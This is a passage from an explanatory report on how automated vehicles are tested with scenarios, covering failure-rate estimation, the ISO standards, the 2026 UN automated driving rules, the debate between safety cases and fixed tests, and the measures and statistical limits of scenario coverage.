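where F(xᵢ) is 1 if the car collides in scenario xᵢ and 0 if it does not. Suppose that in half of 1,000 simulations the other car brakes harder than 5.3 m/s². All 500 of these end in a collision, and each has the weight 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. The sum is 1, and dividing it by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 0.1 per cent.

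The estimate is accurate only if p is. If drivers actually brake that hard in one of every 300 cut-ins, the true rate is more than three times the estimate, and further simulation will not reveal the error. Falsification does not depend on p, since a realistic collision is a problem whatever its exact frequency. But a search that finds no collisions gives no failure rate, and the algorithm may have searched in the wrong place.

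Developers therefore tend to need both. They search for failures while they can still change the car, and estimate the failure rate when they have to decide whether to release it. They should not reuse the failures they have already fixed for the estimate, because the car has been changed to handle them.

### The scenario read as a contract

A scenario with a pass criterion has the same form as a contract. The scenario restricts what the environment may do, so it is an assumption S, and the pass criterion is a guarantee G. A concrete scenario specifies one of the environments that S permits, and a test checks the car only in that environment. If sensor noise varies between runs, a single run is not enough to show that the car satisfies G even in that environment.

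UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, contains a rule that shows both parts. The automated car must avoid a collision with a car that cuts in, provided that:

- the other car is slower and keeps its speed,
- its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and
- the time to collision when it enters the lane is more than v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds, where v is the speed difference in metres per second.

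These three conditions are the assumption, and avoiding the collision is the guarantee. The formula comes from the same kind of calculation as the braking example. Multiplying both sides by v gives a required gap of v² / 12 + 0.35v, which is the distance the automated car closes during a 0.35-second delay and while braking at 6 m/s². At a speed difference of 5 m/s, the required gap is 3.8 metres. If the other car enters the lane with a smaller gap, the rule does not require the automated car to avoid the collision.

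Contracts for different scenario categories apply to the same vehicle, so they combine by conjunction. If the car fulfils one contract for cut-ins and another for pedestrians crossing the road, the combined contract assumes that the environment is in S₁ ∪ S₂ and requires the car to meet the relevant guarantee in each part. To support a claim about the whole ODD, the union of the categories must contain everything the ODD permits. This is the refinement condition A′ ⊆ A again, and measures of scenario coverage are meant to estimate how nearly it holds.

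The comparison also shows how a car can pass a test without facing the situation the test was meant to cover. Suppose the automated car slows sharply as soon as the other car's indicator comes on. By the time the other car enters the lane, the gap is 60 metres, which is outside the logical scenario's range. The contract's assumption is then false, so the contract counts as fulfilled. Slowing early may be prudent or may endanger the car behind, but the run provides no evidence about close cut-ins, so a careful tester would count it separately from the passes.

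Many scenarios also contain an unstated assumption that the other car will not react to the automated car. If the other car follows a fixed script in the simulator, it continues its manoeuvre whatever the automated car does. A human driver might abandon the lane change on seeing the gap close, or take the automated car's hesitation as a signal to go ahead.

### From PEGASUS to the ISO standards

The scenario approach took much of its present form in PEGASUS, a publicly funded German research project that ran from 2016 to 2019 and included carmakers, suppliers and research institutes. The project used the example of a system that drives on motorways at up to 130 km/h. The partners collected recordings, accident data and expert knowledge, turned them into logical scenarios in a database and added pass criteria. They then selected concrete scenarios for simulation, test tracks and public roads,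 and used the results to argue for the system's safety. They described each scenario in six layers: the road, its fixed structures and signs, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, the weather, and digital information.

Two international standards from 2022 set out what a developer should do with such scenarios. One of them, ISO 21448, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise although nothing in the car is broken. A typical case is a camera network that does not recognise an unusual trailer. The developer has to look for conditions that trigger such weaknesses, test the car in scenarios already known to be hazardous, and argue that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is low enough.

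ISO 34502 provides a procedure for testing automated driving on motorways. Testers derive critical scenarios from difficulties with perception, surrounding traffic and vehicle control. They then check whether the car avoids collisions in the scenarios that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Another vehicle cutting in one metre ahead is foreseeable, but the collision is not preventable, so it does not count as a failure.

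ISO 34502 limits testing to foreseeable scenarios, which makes the task finite. A scenario that nobody foresaw falls outside those tests but is still part of the unknown risk that developers should limit under ISO 21448. Neither standard provides a list of scenarios that is sufficient for every car. *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD* finds that the ISO 34502 family lacks detail in places and recommends ISO 29119, the general software testing standard, for processes and documentation.

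### The United Nations rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved rules on automated driving systems. It voted on two identical sets of rules because its member countries belong to two partly overlapping agreements, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
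|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1958 | 1998 |
| Members include | European Union, Japan, South Korea | United States, Canada, China |
| Legal effect | Binding on countries that apply it, which recognise one another's approvals | A template for national rules |
| Takes effect | Around 30 January 2027, unless too many countries object | When a country puts it into national law |

Regulation No. 185 was still formally a draft after the vote. Under the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, countries have six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force on the same day. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that this was expected about a month after the vote, which conflicts with the notice.

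The global technical regulation has no such date. As NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains, each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the regulation, and must notify the forum if it decides it cannot. China published a mandatory national standard on the same day as the treaty notice. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the Chinese standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. In the United States, NHTSA is so far only updating its voluntary guidance.

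#### What manufacturers have to provide

The UN rules also apply to automated driving systems that ask a human to take over in some situations. Every system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must not create unreasonable risk. The manufacturer has to support this in four ways:

- *Safety management system.* The manufacturer sets up processes for managing safety throughout the life of the driving system, and auditors examine them.
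- *Safety case.* The manufacturer submits one for review.
- *Tests.* The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer has to show that each test environment, including the simulator, is credible.
- *In-service monitoring.* After the launch, the manufacturer monitors the vehicles, reports serious events to the authorities promptly and reports wider trends periodically. A recorder in each vehicle stores the relevant data.

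Vehicle approval uses scenarios mainly in the safety case and the tests. According to Shoosmiths' *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, a law firm's summary, the automated driving system has to respond properly in normal, critical and failure scenarios. An annex also lists behaviours of other road users. A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) notes that the annex describes animals as specifically as pedestrians and cyclists. One expert proposed that the definitions also count animals as road users, and others asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects.

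Manufacturers mostly choose their own scenarios, and the rules do not prescribe fixed test procedures. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written by lawyers shortly before the vote, reports that regulators will audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. Neither this summary nor the session report mentions a minimum percentage of scenarios that a manufacturer must cover, so whether coverage is sufficient depends on a judgement about what is foreseeable. A single threshold would also fit badly with rules that let each manufacturer build its own argument.

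The authority can check that judgement with tests of its own. Under a European Commission proposal from April, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), assessors would select scenarios for these confirmatory tests based on the system's function and ODD. They could also use its technical description and the claims in the safety case. For example, an assessor could test a claim that the car handles every cut-in with a gap above 5 metres by trying one at 6 metres in rain. Confirmatory tests can also take place in simulation.

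In-service monitoring can reveal scenarios that everyone missed, but learning about them from crashes is slow. A Commission paper for the working group's October meeting looked at earlier warning signs. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises its test on an American dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832. The score is the probability that the measure ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving, so guessing would score 0.5. Both measures are useful for collecting new scenarios, though the drivers in the data were human.

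### A safety case or fixed tests

The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the drafts rely less on strict test methods and pass-fail criteria than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring. For parts such as brakes or lamps, vehicle regulators usually write a list of tests with pass marks.

One reason for this choice is that a robotaxi in a city centre and a lorry on a motorway need different tests, and any list long enough for both would still leave out most of what they meet. Another is that manufacturers can tune a car to tests they know in advance. With a learned driving system, this may happen without any intent to cheat if developers keep retraining it until it passes.

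Regulation No. 157 also leaves a gap between two of its rules. The cut-in rule assumes that the other car keeps its speed, so it does not apply when a driver cuts in and then brakes. A separate rule requires the automated car to avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes hard, but makes an exception if that car has just cut in and shortened the following distance. Neither rule covers the concrete scenario at the start of this section, so only the regulation's general duty to avoid foreseeable and preventable collisions applies. In a safety case, the manufacturer has to explain why its tests are enough, which gives an assessor a chance to notice such a gap.

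The argument against safety cases is that the manufacturer writes the claims, selects the evidence and has a strong interest in the conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, whose safety case had been completed the year before, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the safety case had missed serious fire hazards and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. One bad safety case doesn't discredit the method, but it shows that a long document can hide a hazard.

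In its comments to NHTSA, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) supports safety cases in principle but makes a similar objection. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly intervenes after the vehicles are on the road. Consumer Reports argues that without independent assessment, a safety case could become a manufacturer's unreviewed statement about itself. It also wants objective criteria for deciding whether a system matches a competent and careful driver.

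The draft guidance to the UN rules contains no such criteria. Under a proposed amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the careful driver would be a general concept, manufacturers would be asked to explain how they apply it, and no approach would be presumed better than another. One manufacturer could compare its car with a mathematical model of an attentive driver, and another could use crash statistics. Both arguments might be sound, but a regulator could not use them to tell which car is safer.

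Under Regulation No. 185 an authority reviews the safety case, so self-certification is less of a concern there. But countries recognise one another's approvals, so much depends on how strict the least demanding authority is. In January, Switzerland asked whether the draft's provisions on the powers of approval authorities also apply to authorities that receive an approval from abroad. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the British representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. A manufacturer can look for an authority with little experience of learned systems, whereas a fixed test would at least give the same result everywhere.

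The rules also leave some gaps for assessors to fill. A British paper for the October meeting lists requirements that have no matching provision for assessment, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. Japan asked the group to consider whether end-to-end systems need separate rules, because their decisions are hard to inspect or reproduce. The group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

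Regulators can use both methods. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, combine performance tests with documentation from the manufacturer. A short list of public tests with pass marks, such as close cut-ins and pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars, would expose plainly inadequate systems and make results comparable. But passing these tests could not show that a car is safe across its ODD, and manufacturers would certainly prepare for them. A safety case with a critical and independent assessor is a more promising way to show safety across the ODD, provided the assessor can choose scenarios the manufacturer has not seen.

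## How scenario coverage is measured

Under the UN rules, manufacturers have to show that they tested enough scenarios. A coverage figure quantifies that claim as the fraction of items on a list, such as weather conditions or manoeuvres, that occur in a test set or a database of recordings. The meaning of "scenario coverage" therefore depends on the list.

To measure coverage, developers divide the possible scenarios into a finite number of classes. They cannot use all concrete scenarios as the denominator, because there are infinitely many and any test set would cover 0 per cent of them.

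| What the list contains | Coverage | What 100% means |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes of the ODD, such as rain or a tunnel | Attributes with at least one scenario / attributes listed | Every listed attribute occurs at least once |
| Scenario categories | Categories with at least one scenario / categories listed | Every listed kind of scenario occurs, with at least one set of values |
| Intervals of a parameter, such as gaps of 5–10 m | Intervals with at least one test / all intervals | Every interval contains a test, perhaps only one |
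| Combinations of t factors | Combinations of values tested / possible combinations | Any t values that can occur together do so in some test |
| Moments in a recording | Moments that belong to a scenario / all moments | The categories describe something at every moment |
| Road users in a recording | Relevant road users with a role in a scenario / all relevant road users | Every relevant road user has a role in some scenario |

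Each coverage figure depends on how good the list of scenarios is. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) requires that the scenario categories at least arguably cover the whole scenario space, or that a reason be given for each exclusion. However, *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reports that practitioners can keep adding scenarios but have no reliable way to tell whether the collection is comprehensive enough.

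### Attributes, moments and road users

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) develops coverage measures for databases of recorded scenarios. It adopts two conditions from earlier work on robot testing: coverage should be a percentage, and 100 per cent should be achievable in practice. Kilometres driven don't qualify because they have no upper limit. The number of failures found doesn't qualify either, because nobody knows how many there are to find.

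Their measure for the ODD uses tags, which are labels such as "truck" or "vehicle changing lane to the left". Let N(l, c) be the number of scenarios in category c that have the tag l. Then

coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(l, c)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories),

where the sum runs over all pairs of a tag and a category, and n is the number of examples the developer wants of each pair. With n = 10, a pair with four examples counts as 0.4 and a pair with 4,000 counts as 1, so a surplus in one pair cannot make up for a gap in another.

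They applied this to highD, the drone recordings of German motorways. They treated each of 109,986 vehicles in turn as the automated car and extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as cut-ins and overtaking. The 18 tags described the types, positions, relative speeds and manoeuvres of vehicles. Every pair of tag and category had at least 12 examples, so coverage(10) was 100 per cent. For n = 100, coverage calculated from their published counts is 96.6 per cent, because nine of the 180 pairs have fewer than 100 examples. Coverage is an average, so it can be high even when a few pairs are rare. For example, there are only 12 scenarios in which the car changes lane with a vehicle behind it in the next lane while some vehicle nearby moves to the right.

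None of the 18 tags concerns weather or light. If the ODD includes rain but the recordings don't, adding a tag for rain would lower coverage(10) from 100 to 94.7 per cent (18/19) without any change to the data. Sometimes 100 per cent is also an unreasonable target, because some scenarios, such as a cut-in on a road with one lane, hardly ever happen.

The other three measures compare the scenarios with the recording they came from. *Time-based coverage* is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario. In highD it was about 75 per cent. In the remaining moments, no other vehicle fitted any of the ten categories, and there may often have been none nearby. Adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would bring the figure to 100 per cent. As de Gelder and colleagues point out, a single "driving on a motorway" category would also do this, while describing almost nothing.

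*Actor-based coverage* is the share of relevant road users who have a role in at least one scenario. The developer decides who is relevant, and may for example include everyone who comes within a certain distance. In highD, coverage was 100 per cent for vehicles up to 10 metres ahead in the same lane. It was lower at 15 metres, because the second car ahead can be that close in a traffic jam and none of the ten categories gave that car a role. Coverage fell much further when vehicles in neighbouring lanes or behind the car also counted.

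A road user may be close to the car at one time and have a role in a scenario only at another. *Actor-over-time-based coverage* therefore averages, across all relevant road users, the share of the relevant time during which each has a role. Suppose two cars are each nearby for ten seconds. One has a role in a scenario throughout, and the other for four seconds. Actor-based coverage is 100 per cent, but coverage over time is (1 + 0.4) / 2, or 70 per cent.

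These three measures can detect a missing category but not missing data. If the recording contains no cyclists, for example, the measures won't show that cyclists are missing. The two kinds of measure also conflict, because a developer who adds rare categories to describe more of the recording will have few examples of them, which tends to lower tag-based coverage.

### Ranges of values

The European research project SUNRISE developed a framework for assessing automated vehicles. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025), the project's review of measures for scenarios, treats coverage as one of six kinds. The others are completeness (whether a scenario's description contains all the necessary information), criticality (how dangerous a scenario is), diversity (how much scenarios differ), exposure (how likely a scenario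 is in traffic) and complexity (how challenging a scenario is).

The review sorts coverage measures by the same two conditions:

- *No percentage.* One measure counts the different sequences of manoeuvres in a recording. The count should level off as the recording grows, but nobody knows at what number.
- *A percentage, but 100 per cent is out of reach.* One method treats each scenario as covering a small region around its parameter values. It divides the volume of all these regions by the volume that unlimited recording would eventually cover, which it extrapolates from the growth so far. Only infinite data would give 100 per cent.
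- *A percentage, and 100 per cent is achievable.* These measures count predefined items, such as tags, states of the vehicle or regions of a map.

One measure in the third group divides the ODD into logical scenarios and checks each parameter separately, so it can miss combinations of values. If each of the six quantities in the cut-in scenario has ten values, ten runs are enough to use every value once. Coverage of the single values is then 100 per cent, but the runs include only 0.001 per cent of the million combinations. If the tester uses the lowest value of every quantity in the first run, the next lowest in the second, and so on, small gaps occur only with gentle braking by the other car and are never tested with hard braking.

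The meaning of a coverage figure also depends on where each range ends. The review describes a method that counts a range as foreseeable, in the sense of UN Regulation No. 157, if it contains 99 per cent of the fitted distribution. Full coverage of that range still leaves out about one cut-in in a hundred, probably including some of the most dangerous.

Some measures are based on activity inside the software instead. *Neuron coverage* is the share of a network's neurons that become active in at least one test. Even 100 per cent coverage would not show which traffic situations the tests contained.

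### Combinations of factors

Testing each value separately can miss failures that need several values at once, but testing all combinations is usually impossible. Take 20 factors with five values each, such as five kinds of weather and five kinds of road. They have

5²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10¹³

combinations. At one second per simulation, testing them all would take about three million years.

*Combinatorial coverage* counts only combinations of a few factors at a time. There are 190 ways to choose two of the 20 factors, and each choice allows 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, which makes 4,750 pairs. There are 1,140 ways to choose three factors, and each choice allows 125 triples of values, which makes 142,500 triples. Each test contains 190 pairs, so 50 well-chosen tests can cover all 4,750. On average, 100 tests with random values would cover 98 per cent of the pairs but only 55 per cent of the triples.

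In lecture slides, Wotawa (2022) combines this method with an ontology, a structured description of the objects in traffic and their relations, to find critical scenarios. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) write in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* that most coverage arguments are limited to single factors or combinations of two or three.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a camera misses a trailer only if the sun is low, the trailer is white and it stands across the road. Four tests are enough to cover every pair of values:

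| Test | Sun | Trailer | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | White | In lane |
| 2 | Low | Dark | Across the road |
| 3 | High | White | Across the road |
| 4 | High | Dark | In lane |

The tests include low sun with a white trailer, low sun with a trailer across the road, and a white trailer across the road. Pair coverage is 100 per cent, but no test combines all three conditions, so the camera passes. With 20 factors the gap is larger. Fifty tests can cover at most 50 of the 125 triples for any three factors, so at least 60 per cent are missing.

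Testing all triples would find this failure but could miss one that needs four factors. Testing larger combinations does not help find failures that depend on a value between the five chosen ones, on a factor outside the 20, or on the order of events, unless one of the factors describes that order. The tester also has to remove impossible combinations, such as a cut-in on a road with one lane, because otherwise coverage could not reach 100 per cent.

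### Patterns of traffic

A fixed list of factors works poorly when the number of road users varies. A scene with two cars has one distance between them, while a scene with ten cars has 45 pairwise distances. Mühlenstädt and Bause therefore represent a scene as a graph in which each road user is a node and an edge means that one road user follows another, drives in a neighbouring lane or comes from the opposite direction.

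They defined 18 small patterns by hand, such as a car with one vehicle ahead and another alongside. Their software searched for these patterns in 17,000 real scenes from Argoverse 2.0, a dataset from six American cities, and in 2,050 scenes they generated with the CARLA simulator. The patterns covered 62 per cent of the nodes. The remaining 38 per cent may include ordinary traffic, since there were only 18 patterns and the two-car patterns counted only when the cars were isolated from other traffic.

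A vehicle moved out of the lane ahead of another at a junction in 8.2 per cent of the real scenes from Argoverse, but in only 0.3 per cent of the simulated scenes from CARLA. Oncoming traffic at a junction appeared in 9.1 per cent of the real scenes and 2.6 per cent of the simulated ones. Even where both datasets contained a pattern, some speeds were nearly absent from the simulation, such as 12 to 15 metres per second for vehicles in the neighbouring lane. A script produced the CARLA traffic partly at random, so these gaps are faults of that script and not necessarily of the simulator.

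Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to turn each graph into 192 numbers, so that similar scenes have similar numbers. This allows a search for real scenes with no simulated scene nearby, without defining patterns first. To compute a percentage, someone has to choose how near a simulated scene must be to count as covering a real one. In either version, 100 per cent would mean only that the simulation contains everything in Argoverse, so a situation missing from both datasets would not count as a gap.

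### Labelling the recordings

Counting the categories in a large set of recordings requires first identifying which categories each scene belongs to. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) automated this step for 90,000 scenes from the test fleet of Nuro, a developer of driverless vehicles. Their list contained 68 types of conflict from an American study of human drivers, such as turning across another vehicle's path. They left out the study's single-vehicle conflicts, such as nearly leaving the road, so a fleet could reach 100 per cent coverage of the list without encountering any of them.

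A large model that processes images and text was trained on labelled scenes and then labelled 80,000 more. SCOUT, a much smaller network, was trained to reproduce these labels from data that the car's perception software already computes. SCOUT needed 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 seconds for the large model and 10 to 15 minutes for a person.

On 2,000 test scenes, SCOUT scored 0.80 on F1 and the large model scored 0.84. F1 combines the share of reported conflicts that are real with the share of real conflicts that the model reports, and a perfect model would score 1. Largely automated software produced the labels for these scenes, though Yildiz and colleagues treat them as human labels. The scores therefore partly measure how well each model agrees with that software.

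Such errors matter most for rare categories. Suppose a type of conflict never occurs in the 90,000 scenes, but the network wrongly detects it once in every 10,000 scenes. The database then appears to contain nine examples, and the category counts as covered. Someone should therefore check the examples of every rare category by hand, which takes little time because there are few of them.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

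All the measures described so far need a finished list of scenarios. Statistics can help estimate how much traffic the list leaves out. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, use the coupon collector's problem, which concerns how many packets a collector has to buy to get every picture in a series.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely scenario categories. When k of them are still missing, the next observation shows a new one with probability k/100, so the wait for it takes 100/k observations on average. The expected total is

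100 × (1/100 + 1/99 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 519.

The last missing category alone takes 100 observations on average. When the probabilities differ, the rarest categories account for most of the observations needed. A category with a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes 100,000 observations on average to appear, and there is a 37 per cent chance that it has not appeared by then.

Hauer and colleagues turn this into a rule for when to stop collecting data:

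1. Sort the recorded scenarios into types and calculate how often each type occurs.
2. Add a hypothetical new type with a chosen probability p, and reduce the other probabilities so that they all add up to 1.
3. Simulate random draws many times, and find the number S of draws within which every type, including the new one, appears in 95 per cent of the simulations.
4. Stop if the database contains more than S scenarios and no new type has turned up among them.

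With 15 types and p = 0.001, S is 2,991. This is almost exactly ln 20 / p, the formula Kalra and Paddock used for miles without a fatality. In another example with the same p but 30 types, the rarest with probability 0.0001, S is about 46,000. The simulation there also runs until the rare known types appear again, which is unnecessary if the only question is whether an unknown type exists.

The rule shows only that a new type with probability p or more would probably have appeared. If 3,000 scenarios have produced no new type, a type with a probability of 1 in 100,000 had only a 3 per cent chance of appearing among them. The list may therefore lack many very rare types, even though Hauer and colleagues call it complete with regard to the chosen confidence values.

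The calculation assumes that observations are independent, that the probabilities stay constant and that someone would recognise a new type. Recordings easily violate the first assumption, because one traffic jam produces many similar scenarios. If scenarios come in groups of ten near-copies, 3,000 of them contain about as much information as 300 independent ones. The probabilities stay constant only if the recordings come from the places where the car will drive. Hauer and colleagues note that drivers have to keep to the right-hand lane where possible on German motorways but not in the United States.

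Developers also choose the number of categories. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, trained a network to sort the highD scenarios into different numbers of categories and applied the same rule. They describe a trade-off between the quality of the categories and the amount of data needed to call them complete. If all categories are equally likely, seeing each at least once takes about 29 observations on average for ten categories and about 7,500 for 1,000. A developer can therefore make a list look complete sooner by merging categories. The network also assigns every scenario to the nearest existing category, so it needs an additional check, such as a maximum distance, to detect a scenario that fits none of them.

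The *Good-Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, does not require anyone to choose a probability for the unknown type. If f₁ is the number of categories seen exactly once in n encounters, the estimated probability that the next encounter belongs to an unseen category is

f₁ / n.

If 40 categories each appear exactly once in 10,000 encounters, the estimated chance that the next encounter belongs to a new category is 0.4 per cent, which gives about 4,000 such encounters in the next million. The reasoning is to leave out one encounter at a time and check whether its category appears among the other 9,999. For exactly 40 of the 10,000 encounters it does not, so an encounter left out at random is new in 0.4 per cent of cases. The next real encounter should be new about as often.

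This estimate also assumes that encounters are independent, that traffic does not change, and that labels are correct. A single mislabelled scene can create a category with one member and raise the estimate, while near-copies from one traffic jam can turn a category seen once into one seen ten times and lower it. The estimate also depends on how finely the categories are divided. It would be 100 per cent if every encounter had its own category and zero if all encounters shared one. It does not measure how many unseen categories there are or how dangerous they are.

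If 0.4 per cent of future encounters belong to unseen categories, the other 99.6 per cent belong to known ones. This second figure is another measure of coverage, which weights each category by how often it occurs. It can be close to 100 per cent even if the database lacks most of the categories that exist.

### Opposite rankings of the same tests

*Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) compared ways to control simulated pedestrians beside a straight two-lane road. A test counted as interesting if a pedestrian stepped into the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. With one pedestrian, random movement produced more different situations than movement trained by trial and error, but only 3.8 per cent of the random tests were interesting, compared with 16.0 per cent of the trained ones. Part of the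 difference in the number of situations arose because the simulator ended each test as soon as it became interesting, which left less time for new situations.

Two measures of coverage can give conflicting results. Suppose an ODD contains 50 scenario categories. Ten common ones each make up 9.5 per cent of encounters, and 40 rare ones each make up 0.125 per cent. Experts who look for unusual situations write test set A, and another team draws test set B mainly from recordings.

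| | Test set A | Test set B |
|---|---|---|
| Common categories included | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Rare categories included | 40 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Share of categories covered | 84% | 40% |
| Share of encounters covered | 24% | 96% |

Set A has more than twice set B's coverage by category but a quarter of set B's coverage by encounter. Tests with set A would miss a fault in any of eight common categories, each of which makes up nearly one encounter in ten, while tests with set B would miss a fault in any of 30 rare categories, each of which makes up one encounter in 800.

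## Whether covered scenarios show that a vehicle is safe

Suppose the teams behind test sets A and B combine their tests, so that all 50 categories are covered, and the car passes them all. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that this would not show that the car is safe in its ODD, because even 100 per cent coverage only records which situations the testers tried, and not how likely a crash is.

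They propose a measure that would answer the question, the probability θ that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from real traffic. If the scenario categories do not overlap,

θ = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + … + pₙθₙ,

where pᵢ is the share of category i in real encounters and θᵢ is the probability that the car fails in an encounter of that category. A developer who infers from covered and passed scenarios that θ is acceptably low relies on six premises:

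1. The scenario description records everything that affects the outcome.
2. The list of categories is complete.
3. The test frequencies match real exposure.
4. Between the tested points, the car behaves much as it does at them.
5. The simulator is faithful.
6. The car, its software and the traffic stay as they were during the tests.

The developer also needs a pass criterion that measures safety. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) raises the question of whether a car behaves correctly when it runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. A collision, by contrast, is a clear failure in most cases.

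### What the description leaves out

A scenario description might record a crossing pedestrian's speed, her distance and the time of day. The neural network that processes the camera images receives pixels, which also depend on the colour of her coat, the wall behind her and the glare from a wet road. If one of these makes the network miss her, two tests with the same recorded values can end differently.

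Practitioners at a car company told Song, Nouri and colleagues (*From Research to Practice*, 2026) that the colour of clothing can make perception software miss a pedestrian partly or entirely. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), the safety engineer Philip Koopman showed a network that missed a person standing next to a light pole. Koopman's *Coverage Driven Metrics* (2020) retells a story about a test car in Australia that misjudged its distance from kangaroos because its software was built on the assumption that an animal's feet are on the ground. A scenario described only as an animal 40 metres ahead would not have captured that problem.

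Developers may fail to identify the missing factor even after many incidents. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about Teslas that braked for no apparent reason. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* reported that the cause of such events was still unknown. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) considers it impossible to anticipate all rare cases, especially for small patches in an image.

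But testers don't have to name every factor, as long as the unnamed ones vary in the tests as they do in traffic. If 2 per cent of pedestrians wear a colour that the network misses, about 150 tests with realistically varied clothing have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the simulator uses the same five pedestrian models in every run, even 150,000 tests may never include that colour. The premise is false as stated, but testers can replace it with the weaker premise that simulated scenes vary as real ones do, and check it by comparing the two.

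### Rare events that are common together

Koopman's 2018 slides contain a calculation about lists of dangerous events. In it, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and its developers drive a billion test miles and fix every problem they find. The result depends on how many kinds of surprise there are.

| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
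| Kinds seen in a billion miles | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million |

In both cases the developers see about 1,000 surprises and fix them all. With 100,000 kinds of surprise, the car is hardly any safer, because 99 per cent of the kinds remain. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that each rare event is very unlikely but rare events are common as a group. Koopman warns in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might not work when surprises are distributed this way.

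Developers can at least tell which case they are in by how often surprises repeat. With 100 kinds of surprise, they see the same ones repeatedly. With 100,000, nearly all of the 1,000 surprises are new, and the Good-Turing estimate would be close to 100 per cent. *Coverage Driven Metrics* recommends tracking how often new surprises appear, but warns that a long stretch without any does not mean the list is complete.

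Many of the missing events are new combinations of ordinary things. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) mentions sudden braking in dense traffic on a curved road in moderate rain. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes a person holding the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a road worker holding up the sign, the car has to wait until the worker turns it round. Any list will include pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but it may not distinguish between these two cases.

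Categories can also be missing because they are hard to simulate. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, used a language model to turn American crash reports into test scenarios. Of the 1,911 reports with a readable description, they kept only the 235 (12 per cent) in which both vehicles were driving straight on or turning, since these crashes were easy to reproduce in their simulator. This was reasonable for a demonstration, but a developer who built a whole test programme this way would leave out most of the recorded crashes. Parashar and Fan also point out that a standard test in which the car ahead brakes varies only the speeds and ignores factors such as roadworks.

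The weak point in Koopman's calculation is its assumption that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. If each of the 1,000 fixes also removed 49 similar kinds, half of the 100,000 kinds would be gone and the distance between surprises would double. For example, a car that stops for any unidentified object in its path does not need separate categories for sofas and ladders. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* also notes that a rare case is not always difficult, even if nobody saw it during development. A commenter in *What's hard about long tails*, a LessWrong discussion, argues that fields differ in how rare failures must become, and that testing can be enough in some. Koopman also put a question mark after the claim that real traffic has a heavy tail.

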